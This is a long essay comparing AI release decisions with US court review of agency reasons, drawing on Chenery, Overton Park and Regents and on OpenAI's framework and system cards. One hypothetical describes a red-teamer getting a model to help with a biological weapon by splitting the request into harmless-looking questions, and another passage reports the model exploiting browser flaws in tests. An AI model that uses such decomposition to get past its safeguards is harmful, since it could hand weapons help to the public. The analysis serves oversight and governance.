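# Contemporaneous Records and After-the-Fact Reasons in AI Release Decisions

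## How AI releases are decided and how courts review agency decisions

A release decision is a developer's decision to make an AI model, or a changed version of one, available to a given group of users. A handful of private companies make these decisions for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and they mostly follow procedures they wrote themselves. Outsiders usually learn the reasons from what the company publishes at launch or afterwards. By contrast, when someone challenges a US government agency's decision, a court looks at the reasons the agency gave when it acted and the material it had at the time, and generally disregards better reasons that lawyers find later. Whether outside reviewers should treat a company's reasons for a launch the same way depends partly on how launches come about and partly on the purpose of the courts' practice.

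### From a trained model to a launch

Release decisions usually start from a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before the developer may continue developing a model or release it. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) counted four companies that had published a framework and sixteen that had committed to doing so.

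OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of AI capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical threshold creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards during development too. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, but in September the company still applied both thresholds to its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

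The sequence begins before deployment, when OpenAI runs every covered model through automated capability tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Testers try to measure the model's full ability by using the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological threat. Astra scored about 56% on a set of virology questions, above the 31% threshold, and 41% on questions about published laboratory protocols, below the 54% threshold. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, its raw score was 63% against a threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Astra also cleared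 the threshold on the fourth test.

Staff put such results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group uses judgment to compare the results with the framework. Astra scored above the threshold on three of four tests. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, but called this a precaution and said further laboratory studies might overturn the rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a similar case. That coding model passed all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and applied the rating anyway because it could not rule the capability out.

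On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that the model was Critical. Part of the new evidence came from expert-led assessments in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. The same scores can evidently support different ratings, or the same rating for different reasons, so an outsider who has only the scores does not know why the company decided as it did.

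For a model that crosses a threshold, OpenAI staff also write a Safeguards Report. They describe the ways severe harm could arise in that deployment, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, the remaining risk and any notable gaps in the information. The advisory group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions.

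The group can only recommend. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that company leadership would brief this committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Under the framework, the committee can demand reports and review a decision, and the board can reverse one, but the framework does not require a launch to wait for that review.

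OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. It does not promise to keep an internal record of the chief executive's own reasons, although it does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments. A companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules, comes closer to requiring such a record. Under it, OpenAI documents a justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions in which the justification might stop holding. The framework sets no deadline for writing the justification.

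Buhl and colleagues propose that developers write a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer prepares it before the release decision, another party reviews it, and only then does it go to the people who decide. If they receive only a file of scores and a recommendation, somebody may have to supply the argument later, perhaps from memory, and the people who remember may have moved on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that most general risk management standards include recording and reporting, though they left that subject out of their own survey to keep it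 manageable.

The last step is publishing a system card, the developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, which usually comes out at or after launch. The law now requires some developers to publish such reports. On 1 September OpenAI announced that it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later it launched the model and published the system card, along with a summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got access first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers to follow within days.

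OpenAI kept changing the card after that. On 9 September it expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests and removed a comparison chart that it thought was confusing. On 22 September it corrected the scores on a health benchmark after finding a mistake in the setup. To its credit, OpenAI logs these changes openly, with dates. Still, someone who opens the card in October is reading a different text from the one published at launch, and both versions may differ from what the chief executive read before deciding. The sentence that announces Astra's ratings also doesn't identify who settled them beyond "we determined". OpenAI was a little more specific in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, where it wrote that the advisory group and company leadership had reviewed earlier models' cybersecurity results.

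### What a court does with an agency's decision

In American federal law, an agency is an authority of the US government, such as the Environmental Protection Agency or the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress gives it a task by statute. The agency carries out the task by writing general rules, such as a limit on a pollutant, and by deciding individual cases, such as an application for a licence. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how agencies do this and what a court may do when somebody objects. A person harmed by a final agency decision can usually ask a federal court to review it.

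Under the Act, the court can order an agency to take a step it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. It can set aside a decision that violates the Constitution, exceeds the powers Congress granted or skips a required procedure. It must also set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and this ground often matters most for judgments about risk.

The legal meaning of "arbitrary and capricious" is broader than the everyday sense of acting on a whim. The usual statement of the test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case. An agency acts arbitrarily if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view.

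The agency in that case had told carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. It then withdrew the requirement because most manufacturers planned to use belts that drivers could detach, and it doubted that those would do much good. It never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court held that the agency could not drop the whole requirement without addressing such an obvious alternative, but it did not decide that airbags were worth the money. The test is therefore mostly about the agency's reasoning. A judge must uphold a lawful choice that the agency thought through and explained, even if the judge would have chosen differently.

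When a decision fails the test, the court normally remands it, sending it back to the agency to explain properly or make again. The court often cancels the decision in the meantime but sometimes leaves it in force. A remand is not a finding that the agency chose wrongly, so the agency may return with the same decision and a better explanation, and win.

A court may uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision (*SEC v. Chenery*). The court reviews the decision on the full administrative record, which is the material that was before the agency at the time (*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*).

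Neither rule binds a private company such as OpenAI, which is not an authority of the US government, so no court reviews model launches under them. If Congress required a federal licence for frontier models, a court could apply both rules to the agency's decision to grant or refuse one, but not to the company's own decision to launch. People can sue a developer under other law, such as negligence. In those cases, the company can generally defend itself with evidence and arguments it put together after the event.

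### Whether a reviewer should borrow the rules

Suppose a developer launches a model on Monday. Its files from before the launch contain the test results and a one-page recommendation from its safety group to release the model because it scored below the threshold for help with biological weapons. On Wednesday an outside researcher shows that the company set up the test badly and that the true score is above the threshold. On Friday the company publishes a blog post saying the launch was safe anyway because its monitoring system would catch anyone who tried to misuse the model in this way. That reason does not appear in any document from before Monday.

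The monitoring may well be excellent, but a reviewer still has to work out what the Friday post is evidence of. A reviewer is anyone outside the deciding group who checks a release decision, such as an auditor, a regulator, a court or a board committee. The contemporaneous record consists of the documents that existed when the company decided and that nobody has altered since. It contains one reason, which the researcher has just refuted. Monitoring is an after-the-fact reason, or what lawyers call a post hoc rationalization, because no record from the time shows that the decision-maker relied on it.

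If the safety group's recommendation had cited monitoring as a second reason for release, the Friday post would be an elaboration, a fuller statement of a reason already on file. If the company launched on Monday because a competitor was about to, monitoring is a pretext, a stated reason that was not the real one. Readers cannot tell from the post alone which of these happened, because an executive who had monitoring in mind on Monday but never wrote it down would publish much the same text as one who first thought of it on Thursday night.

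The reviewer must decide whether to count the new reason given on Friday. A court reviewing an agency in this position would disregard that reason and remand, without first asking whether the monitoring was any good. A reviewer who did the same would treat the launch as unjustified on the reasons given at the time, even if the model was in fact safe. Developers would then have a strong motive to keep a decision file, a set of documents showing what they decided, when, on what evidence and why. A reviewer who accepted the Friday reason would avoid condemning a safe launch over poor paperwork, but would be judging the model rather than the decision. A capable company can also nearly always find some reason by Friday.

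## The rule that a decision stands on the reasons given for it

The rule against defending a decision with reasons offered later grew out of a dispute over utility shares in the 1940s. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, first lost in the Supreme Court because its lawyers defended an order with a reason the SEC had not given. The SEC then reached the same result with a new explanation, and won.

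### The managers' shares

Federal Water Service Corporation held shares in water, gas and electricity companies in thirteen states. Under a 1935 statute, it needed the SEC's approval to reorganize, and the SEC could approve only a plan that was "fair and equitable" to the people it affected.

The company's managers controlled it through a special class of common stock. The SEC would not accept their early reorganization plans because they gave that class a stake in the new company. Their fourth plan, filed in March 1940, cancelled the class and gave nearly all of the new company to the holders of preferred stock, shares with a prior claim on dividends. While the SEC was considering these plans, the managers bought 12,407 preferred shares, about 8% of them. They paid roughly $328,000 for shares that would have a book value of about $1.16 million in the new company, and they said openly that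 they were buying to protect their position.

The managers had bought their shares through brokers at market prices and hidden nothing, and the SEC did not accuse them of fraud. But the SEC reasoned that managers are fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to look after others' interests, and that fiduciaries may not trade in a company's shares while its reorganization is pending. In September 1941 it approved an amended plan that required the managers to give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest.

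The managers challenged the order, and the case became the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), which lawyers call *Chenery I*. The SEC had written that it was only applying principles the courts had already established. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, found that the cases it cited dealt with other matters, such as a scheme to defraud creditors and the duties of formal trustees. No court had forbidden directors to buy their own company's shares merely because they were directors, as the SEC conceded. The SEC's stated ground was therefore a legal mistake, which judges could correct themselves.

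By then the SEC's lawyers had a better argument. They told the Court that managers largely control the timing and terms of a reorganization, that the SEC had studied many reorganizations, and that a strict ban was a sensible use of its expertise. Frankfurter agreed that the SEC had the power to make such a judgment but found that it had not made one, so its order had to be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

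Frankfurter had to explain why courts should treat agencies more strictly than trial judges. An appeals court will uphold a trial judge's correct result even if the judge gave the wrong reason, because it can supply the right legal reason itself and sending the case back would waste time. It cannot do so when the result depends on a fact that only a jury may find and no jury has found. Frankfurter thought an agency's policy judgment was like the jury's finding. Congress had asked the SEC to decide what was fair to investors, so judges who upheld the order on a policy the SEC had never adopted would be making the policy themselves.

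Justice Hugo Black, writing for three dissenters, thought this was a waste of time too. He wrote that the Court accepted that the SEC could do exactly what it had done, and was sending the case back so that the SEC could revise its language. He also thought the SEC had obviously drawn on its experience, even if it had not made a show of doing so. His objection shows that the rule can be hard to apply. On paper, a reason the agency never held can look much like one it held but expressed badly, and a generous reader will find more in the original document than a strict one.

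Nine days before the ruling, Frankfurter (1943) wrote to Chief Justice Harlan Stone that a general SEC rule against such trading would have changed the case. He explained that he had only hinted at this in the opinion because he did not want the SEC to take it as a suggestion.

### The same result on new reasons

The SEC took up the matter again, and the managers asked it to treat their shares like everyone else's. Nobody offered new evidence, according to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*. The SEC refused the managers' request in February 1945.

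This time the SEC gave its own reasons under the 1935 statute. Managers of a holding company set dividend and accounting policies, which affect the price of its shares. In a reorganization they also draft the plan, can amend it at any time, and have special opportunities to learn what the SEC is likely to accept. A manager who buys shares during this period has a motive to use those powers to keep the price down, and may be influenced by that motive without noticing. The SEC thought it would be practically impossible to prove that this had not happened in a particular case, so it refused to let the managers profit, though it did not question their good faith.

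The appeals court thought *Chenery I* had ruled this out. In 1947 the Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the SEC in *Chenery II*. Justice Frank Murphy wrote that the earlier ruling had rejected only the SEC's reasons. Afterwards the SEC had a duty "to deal with the problem afresh" and was free to reach the same answer.

Murphy restated the rule as applying to judgments that the agency alone has authority to make. The agency must also state its basis clearly, because a court should not have to "guess at the theory underlying the agency's action". An agency can therefore lose because its reason was bad or because its reason was unclear.

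Justice Robert Jackson, joined by Frankfurter, complained that the order, the evidence and the statute were all the same as before, and that the SEC was winning on its accumulated experience of a problem it had never met. He was surely right that little had changed for the managers, who still lost the profit on their shares. But by 1945 the SEC had made a policy judgment and explained it, which it had not done in 1941, so a court could now check whether that judgment was rational and within the statute.

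Under the two cases, an agency cannot defend an old decision with a reason it supplies later. It can make a new decision for a better reason, but it has to reconsider the matter and might change its mind. In the Monday launch example, the developer's chief executive could review the corrected test score and the evidence about monitoring, then decide on Friday whether to keep the model available. A reviewer following *Chenery II* could accept that decision on its new reasons. The decision would cover the model's availability only from Friday onwards, so the Monday launch would still rest on a wrong score.

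### Arguments, affidavits and elaborations

Most agencies that lose a lawsuit over their reasons would rather add to their explanation than start again. Whether a court allows this depends partly on who adds to the explanation, but mostly on what the agency originally said.

An agency's lawyers cannot supply in court a reason that the agency left out of its decision. In *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States*, a 1962 Supreme Court case, the Interstate Commerce Commission had licensed a new trucking company after a union boycott disrupted freight service in Nebraska. It had not explained why it chose this over ordering the existing truckers to carry the freight. Its lawyers offered an explanation in court, but the justices refused to uphold the decision on that basis. Lawyers can still defend the reasons the agency did give.

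A sworn statement from an official who took part in the decision can fail in the same way as a lawyer's explanation, as it did in the D.C. Circuit's *At & T Information Systems, Inc. v. General Services Administration* (1987). The General Services Administration (GSA), which was modernizing the government's telephone systems, had chosen AT&T's bid for New England. Three days later, a competitor asked to see the whole proposal under the Freedom of Information Act. AT&T objected, in detail, that releasing its unit prices would hurt it in the bidding for other regions. The GSA replied that it had "carefully considered" these comments and would release the prices anyway, but gave no reason.

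After AT&T sued, an official in the GSA's procurement office signed a declaration explaining why the agency had rejected the objection, and the trial judge relied on it. The D.C. Circuit reversed and told the GSA to develop its reasons properly, without saying whether the GSA should release the prices. The judges wrote that new material should be "merely explanatory of the original record", but the GSA's letter contained no reasoning for the declaration to explain.

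The GSA had relied on *Camp v. Pitts*, a 1973 case in which the Supreme Court did allow a later explanation. A federal banking regulator had turned down an application for a new bank in a short letter, saying the area did not need one. Because the letter gave the deciding reason, the Court held that judges who needed to know more about it could get affidavits or testimony from the officials. An affidavit is therefore an acceptable form of explanation. The regulator could say more about the lack of need because he had cited it when he refused the application, whereas the GSA had cited no reason when it made its decision.

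Courts distinguish between elaborating on an original reason and giving a new one. The original explanation can be very short, but it has to identify the ground for the decision. In *Alpharma v. Leavitt* (2006), the D.C. Circuit let an agency give an "amplified articulation" of a point it had earlier stated only as a bare conclusion. If a developer's safety group wrote before launch that "monitoring is adequate to catch misuse", the company could later explain why it thought so. If the group wrote only that it had carefully considered all relevant risks, an argument about monitoring would be new.

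### The later memo in *Regents*

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court justices disagreed about how far this rule goes. The case concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a 2012 program that let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States illegally as children stay for renewable two-year periods and apply for permission to work.

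In September 2017 the Attorney General advised the Department of Homeland Security that DACA was unlawful. The next day the department's acting head, Elaine Duke, decided to end it, giving the same reason. Several groups sued, and one trial judge found Duke's explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide a fuller one. In June 2018 her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo in which she "declined to disturb" Duke's decision and offered three reasons for it. She repeated that DACA was illegal. She added that even if it were legal, there was enough doubt about its legality that the department should avoid the risk. She also gave policy reasons, including that Congress should make such changes and that officials should decide cases individually.

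Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, held that the department could either elaborate on Duke's reasons or make a new decision, with whatever procedure that required, for any reasons it liked. Nielsen had chosen to elaborate, so Roberts compared the two memos. The claim that DACA was illegal appeared in both, but the claim that it was legally doubtful and the policy reasons appeared only in Nielsen's. Roberts distinguished legal doubt from illegality, which the government had treated as closely related, because an agency may reasonably do nothing about a doubtful program, while an illegal one presumably requires some action. He therefore disregarded everything except the claim of illegality.

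Duke's memo was not enough on its own to justify the decision. The Attorney General's legal objection concerned the benefits that came with the program, such as work permits, and Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without those benefits. She also had not considered how far people had built their lives around the program. Nielsen had at least addressed this last point, but the majority would not consider her memo.

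Justice Brett Kavanaugh would have considered Nielsen's memo. In his view, the bar on after-the-fact reasons covers explanations that an agency's lawyers produce during litigation, as in *Burlington*, but not an official explanation by the head of the agency. Nielsen had the authority to keep or reverse Duke's decision, and Kavanaugh considered her explained decision to keep it an agency action in its own right. He read *Camp v. Pitts* as a case about decisions on individual applications, where a court naturally looks at what happened in the original proceeding, and saw no reason to extend it to a general policy. He also thought it odd that the Court ignored a cabinet secretary's explanation and then sent the case back for an explanation from the same department, which could apparently resubmit Nielsen's memo under a new label.

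Roberts replied that the problem with a late reason is "the timing, not the speaker". The Court had rejected late explanations from officials before, not just from lawyers, and had applied the rule to general policies as well as individual cases. His main reasons of principle were that the public should be able to respond to an agency's real grounds and that courts should not have to review reasons that keep changing. Eidelson (2020), in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, called the majority's reasons for refusing the memo sound, but he was not a neutral observer, having co-written a brief for some of the challengers.

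Roberts and Kavanaugh both quoted *Alpharma*, Roberts to show that an agency may amplify an earlier point and Kavanaugh to show that the rule is "not a time barrier". They disagreed largely about whether Nielsen had made a new decision. Roberts had the better evidence on that point, because Nielsen wrote that she was leaving Duke's decision in place, and the government had told the trial judge that her memo was additional explanation for that decision. Kavanaugh's complaint about wasted time is harder to answer.

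The dispute matters for system cards because developers write the cards themselves. Under Kavanaugh's version, a reviewer would exclude little beyond what a company's lawyers argued in a lawsuit or an inquiry. A system card, a revised card or a blog post could count as an official explanation, however late it appeared, if the people who made the release decision endorsed it. The reviewer would still need to know who those people were, and the phrase "we determined" does not identify them.

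Under the majority's version, the date of an explanation matters. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on the day it launched the model, so the original text could serve as an explanation given at the time if the decision-maker relied on it. A justification that first appeared in a revision three weeks later could do so only if it expanded on one already on record. This seems the more useful test to apply to a developer. The same company decides on the launch, explains it and sells the product, so the fact that an explanation is official is weak evidence that it was the real reason.

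### When sending a decision back would be pointless

The Administrative Procedure Act tells judges to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", under which a court overlooks a mistake that did no harm instead of sending the decision back. This rule fits awkwardly with *Chenery I*, which was decided three years before the Act. If the agency is supposed to decide what to do about its own mistake, it is unclear when a judge may decide that the mistake made no difference.

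In *A Small Step to a Better APA*, published in Notice & Comment, the law professor Nicholas Bagley describes how appeals courts excuse some agency errors, most often in immigration and disability cases. Some of these errors are about minor facts. More controversially, courts sometimes excuse a serious error because the evidence is so strong that the judges feel sure the agency would decide the same way again.

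The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises banks, had removed a bank's chief executive, barred him from the industry and fined him over a mismanaged loan. An appeals court found that the agency had made legal errors but upheld the penalties because of the substantial evidence against him. The justices unanimously sent the case back to the agency. According to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update*, another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, took *Calcutt* to mean that a court must send a flawed decision back unless the law required the agency to reach the same result.

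The Supreme Court corrected that reading two years later in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to let two companies sell e-cigarette products in dessert, candy and fruit flavors. It found that they lacked good enough evidence that the products' benefits over tobacco-flavored ones outweighed the risk to young people. The FDA had told applicants that it would consider their marketing plans, including how they would keep the products away from minors, but it then did not look at them. It no longer disputed that this was a mistake, but argued that the mistake was harmless because no marketing plan could have made up for the missing scientific evidence.

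The Court agreed that the Fifth Circuit had read *Calcutt* too broadly. A court need not send a case back to the agency if the error had no bearing on the agency's procedure or the substance of its decision. In some cases, the same is true if only one of a great many factual findings was unsound. But showing that the agency would have reached the same result anyway is not always enough. The Court did not decide whether the FDA's error was harmless, and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider the question. Nineteen days later, in *No. 24-474*, the Court sent back a similar FDA case for reconsideration in light of the ruling.

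The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) describes the limits of the harmless-error rule as still unclear. In his Notice & Comment post, Bagley says he would like courts to forgive more errors. He argues that officials would not become careless just because a court might excuse their mistakes years later, since they have plenty of other reasons to do the job properly.

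Excusing an agency's error is sometimes easy to reconcile with *Chenery*. If an agency gave several sufficient reasons and one turns out to be wrong, a court that upholds the decision is still relying on what the agency said. Excusing the error is harder to reconcile with *Chenery* when judges predict that the agency would have reached the same result on grounds it never considered, because they are then relying on their own judgment.

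A reviewer of a model launch could draw the same distinction. If a safety group recommended release because the model scored far below the threshold on each of five tests, and one score was slightly wrong, the reviewer could reasonably overlook the error. In the Monday example, the developer recorded only one reason and it was false, so the error was not harmless, even if the chief executive would probably have found the monitoring good enough.

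## The whole record: what a reviewer may look at

To tell an original reason from a later one, a court needs the papers the agency had when it decided. The Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to review "the whole record" but does not define what belongs in it. The leading case on the phrase, decided twenty-five years after the Act, was a dispute over a highway in Memphis, Tennessee.

### A highway through Overton Park

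Overton Park covers 342 acres near the center of Memphis and contains a zoo, a golf course and 170 acres of forest. Tennessee wanted to run Interstate 40 through it as a six-lane expressway, which would have destroyed 26 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest of the park. Under a federal statute, the Secretary of Transportation could approve money for a road through a public park only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the project included all possible planning to limit the harm. Secretary John Volpe gave final approval in November 1969. He did not explain why no other route would work, or why a different design could not spare more of the park. Residents and conservation groups sued.

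The government answered with affidavits, written for the lawsuit, to show that the Secretary had made the decision himself and had good grounds for it. The challengers filed affidavits contradicting these and asked to question a former Federal Highway Administrator who had taken part in the decision. Two lower courts refused the request and ruled for the government. *Administrative Records and the Courts* (Gavoor and Platt, 2018) recounts that more affidavits followed at the Supreme Court, and that the government's lawyer handed two of them to his opponent minutes before the argument. One was from Secretary Volpe, who was out of town and had approved it by telephone.

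Marshall (1971), writing for the Court in *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, first rejected the government's view that "prudent" let the Secretary weigh the park against cost, safety and other factors as he saw fit. That comparison would nearly always favor a road through a park, because the public already owns the land and nobody lives there. Marshall concluded that Congress must have wanted parks to count for more. The Secretary could approve the route only if the alternatives had unusual problems or involved extraordinary cost or community disruption.

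Marshall wrote that no statute required formal findings, so Volpe's failure to make them did not by itself invalidate his decision. But the affidavits gave after-the-fact reasons and were not the whole record. The Court sent the case back to the trial judge for a new review based on all the papers Volpe had before him when he decided. If those papers did not reveal his reasons, the judge could ask officials to explain them. Volpe could also write findings late, but the judge would have to view them critically.

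Justice Hugo Black, joined by Justice William Brennan, would have sent the matter directly back to Secretary Volpe. Black found not one word in the record showing that the Secretary had tried to obey the statute. Justice Harry Blackmun was more forgiving. He thought the record was sketchy because the project was more than a decade old and Congress had changed the rules partway through.

### What the trial judge found

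Marshall had written as if a record was ready for prompt review. When the case returned to Brown's courtroom, the government's lawyers said they needed at least six weeks to assemble the record, and they filed it more than four months after the Supreme Court's ruling (Brown, 1972, *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe*). Brown let the challengers question officials, including Volpe, partly to find out whether the record was complete. The trial took twenty-five days and produced 240 exhibits.

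Volpe remembered considering other routes, but Brown found the evidence against this overwhelming. The government had told the Supreme Court that Volpe's approval concerned the road's design and not its route. The assistant secretary who advised Volpe on such matters testified that nobody had asked him to look into alternatives. He had also said in his own press release that "the route of the highway had previously been determined". No document in the record showed Volpe considering other routes. Brown concluded that Volpe had probably doubted he had the power to move the road.

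The government argued that none of this mattered if the record could support the park route. Brown agreed that it could, but thought it could equally support the opposite decision. He sent the matter back because choosing between the two was the Secretary's job. This applies the reasoning of *Chenery I* to documents, since good evidence for a decision in the file does not show that anyone based the decision on it.

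Volpe ordered a new environmental study and held more hearings. In January 1973 his highway officials advised him that there was no feasible and prudent alternative to the park. Six days later he refused to approve the route, saying he could not make that finding. Tennessee complained that he had not identified an alternative either. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe*, Brown (1973) ordered the department to give a definite answer within 45 days. The appeals court reversed. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park, Inc. v. Brinegar*, Celebrezze (1974) explained that the statute only limited what the Secretary could approve and left it to the state to propose another road.

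A later Secretary, Brock Adams, rejected every remaining plan to go over, through or under the park, according to The Commercial Appeal's *'We Are Through With Overton Park,' Officials Say, Ending Decades Of Delay*. Interstate 40 now follows the northern beltway around Memphis, as the Federal Highway Administration notes in its history of the dispute. After its remand, the SEC had reached the same result as before, while Volpe reversed his earlier decision. But new environmental laws and noise standards had come in by then, and these may also have influenced him, along with the order to reconsider.

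The law professor Peter Strauss had watched the case from inside the Solicitor General's office, which represents the government in the Supreme Court. Two decades later he spent a week in Memphis reading old newspapers and other materials, and he interviewed the challengers' lawyers. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park*, he argues that the Court misjudged the politics. Marshall's opinion rested mainly on the idea that politics could not be trusted to protect parks, but a long political fight over the route had already won many changes to the plans, though it had not moved the road. The government had written its brief in the two weeks around Christmas, and the justices never learned of that fight. They also never learned that the city's ring roads ran through largely Black neighborhoods, while the park route threatened white homes and a park that, when planning began, admitted Black residents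 only on Tuesdays.

*Concrete Leviathan* (Arcadi, 2023) contrasts the case with the failed attempt to stop the same interstate from cutting through a Black community in Nashville, and argues that the law that emerged helped entrench racial inequality. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (Strauss, 2004) presents the decision as part of a quick shift, not welcomed by everyone, from political to judicial control over such projects.

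Strauss's history supports the case against judging a decision from a lawsuit's filings, which were all the Supreme Court had, but it does not show that Volpe considered other routes. Ordering the full record was a sensible but partial solution, because an agency's files may leave out political events that everybody involved took for granted. Strauss relied partly on newspapers and interviews.

### What belongs in the record, and who assembles it

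The administrative record is everything that was before the decision-maker, directly or through staff, including material that cuts against the decision. A court has to check whether the agency ignored an important problem, and it can hardly do so from the favorable papers alone. Hurst (2021), in *The Scope of Evidentiary Review in Constitutional Challenges to Agency Action*, reports that courts generally include what the agency as a whole considered, not just what reached the person in charge. Gavoor and Platt think this goes too far and would include only what the decision-maker considered. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

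The agency assembles the record itself, usually after somebody sues. Few agencies build one as they go. In appeals courts, the agency must file either the record or a certified list of its contents. Records vary widely in size. Gavoor and Platt mention one of 761 pages and another of more than a million.

Courts presume that the agency has filed everything, because they presume that officials do their jobs properly and the agency knows best what it considered. A challenger generally needs "clear evidence" to overcome this. Sometimes the record itself supplies that evidence, for example by referring to a report that is not in it. Otherwise, Gavoor and Platt would require the challenger to describe the missing document, give its date, say when and to whom it was presented, and give solid grounds for thinking the decision-maker considered it, which is hard for someone who has never seen the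 document. Challengers often get missing papers through the Freedom of Information Act, which does not cover private companies.

Suppose a red-teamer, paid by the developer to attack its own model, posted a warning in an internal chat channel on the Friday before the Monday launch. She had gotten the model to help with a biological weapon by splitting the request into harmless-looking questions, and she thought the company should delay the launch. Two engineers replied, but nobody copied the message into the launch folder, which held only the test results and the safety group's recommendation.

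If the company gave a reviewer that folder as its record, the presumption of completeness would protect the company, because an outsider could not describe a message in a channel she did not know existed. The reviewer would have a reason to look further if the recommendation mentioned "red-team feedback" without attaching any. A reviewer who wants to find such warnings should probably not presume the record is complete until somebody has searched the places where staff talk.

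### Drafts and internal advice

Agencies often leave out drafts and internal advice, and courts disagree about whether they may. The dispute over ending DACA, which later became *Regents*, began with a fight about this. In 2017 the government filed only documents that were not "deliberative", leaving out the internal discussion behind the decision. The challengers said thousands of pages were missing. The trial judge gave the government ten days to add all emails, notes, memoranda and other materials it had considered "directly or indirectly", including those considered by anyone who had advised the secretary. An appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court put the order on hold and then set aside the appeals court's ruling, but only because the trial judge should first have decided whether the courts could hear the case. The judge then decided that question and again ordered the government to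 add to the record.

The Justice Department has changed its position on what belongs in the record. In 1999 its environmental division advised agencies to include even documents that the final decision-maker had not seen or known about. The next year, guidance for federal prosecutors' offices added drafts that had circulated outside the author's immediate office, if the changes to them reflected significant input into the decision. Memos from 2008 and 2017 instead excluded deliberative material. In the DACA case the appeals court still used the 1999 guidance against the government. Earlier rulings were also inconsistent. In 1994 a judge in Washington State accepted a record even though thousands of pages of notes and working papers had been destroyed, while in 2003 a West Virginia judge treated proposals, revisions and final drafts as a normal part of a rulemaking record.

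Agencies also have a deliberative process privilege, which lets them withhold internal advice and opinions so that officials can speak frankly before a decision. The privilege generally does not protect purely factual material. An agency that withholds a document as privileged can be made to list it, and a judge can then check the claim. If the agency instead leaves the document out of the record altogether, the challenger may not learn that it exists.

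The red-teamer's message contains both facts about the model (how she got past the safeguards) and advice (that the company should delay). A developer that followed the Justice Department's later position might leave out the whole message as internal discussion. A reviewer who applied the privilege instead could let the company black out the advice, but would still see the account of the attack. This seems clearly better for a safety review, because the reviewer gets the test results and testers can still speak frankly, as they need to.

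### Warnings that staff never sent up

A Secretary of Transportation does not read every traffic study, and a chief executive does not read every chat channel. The words "directly or indirectly" partly address this problem, because a decision-maker indirectly considers any document that staff used to write the summary they read. Gavoor and Platt argue that courts should defer to agencies and review only what the decision-maker considered, because other evidence could cast the decision in an unfavorable light. They are right that a document nobody consulted cannot explain a decision. But a court also has to ask what the agency overlooked, and a narrow record would give staff an incentive to keep bad news to themselves.

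Some trial courts in Washington, D.C., have used a broader test. A challenger can add a document to the record if the agency knew about it when making the decision and the document is directly related and adverse to that decision. The challenger does not have to prove that the decision-maker read it. The test does not specify how many people in an agency must know about a document for the agency to count as knowing about it.

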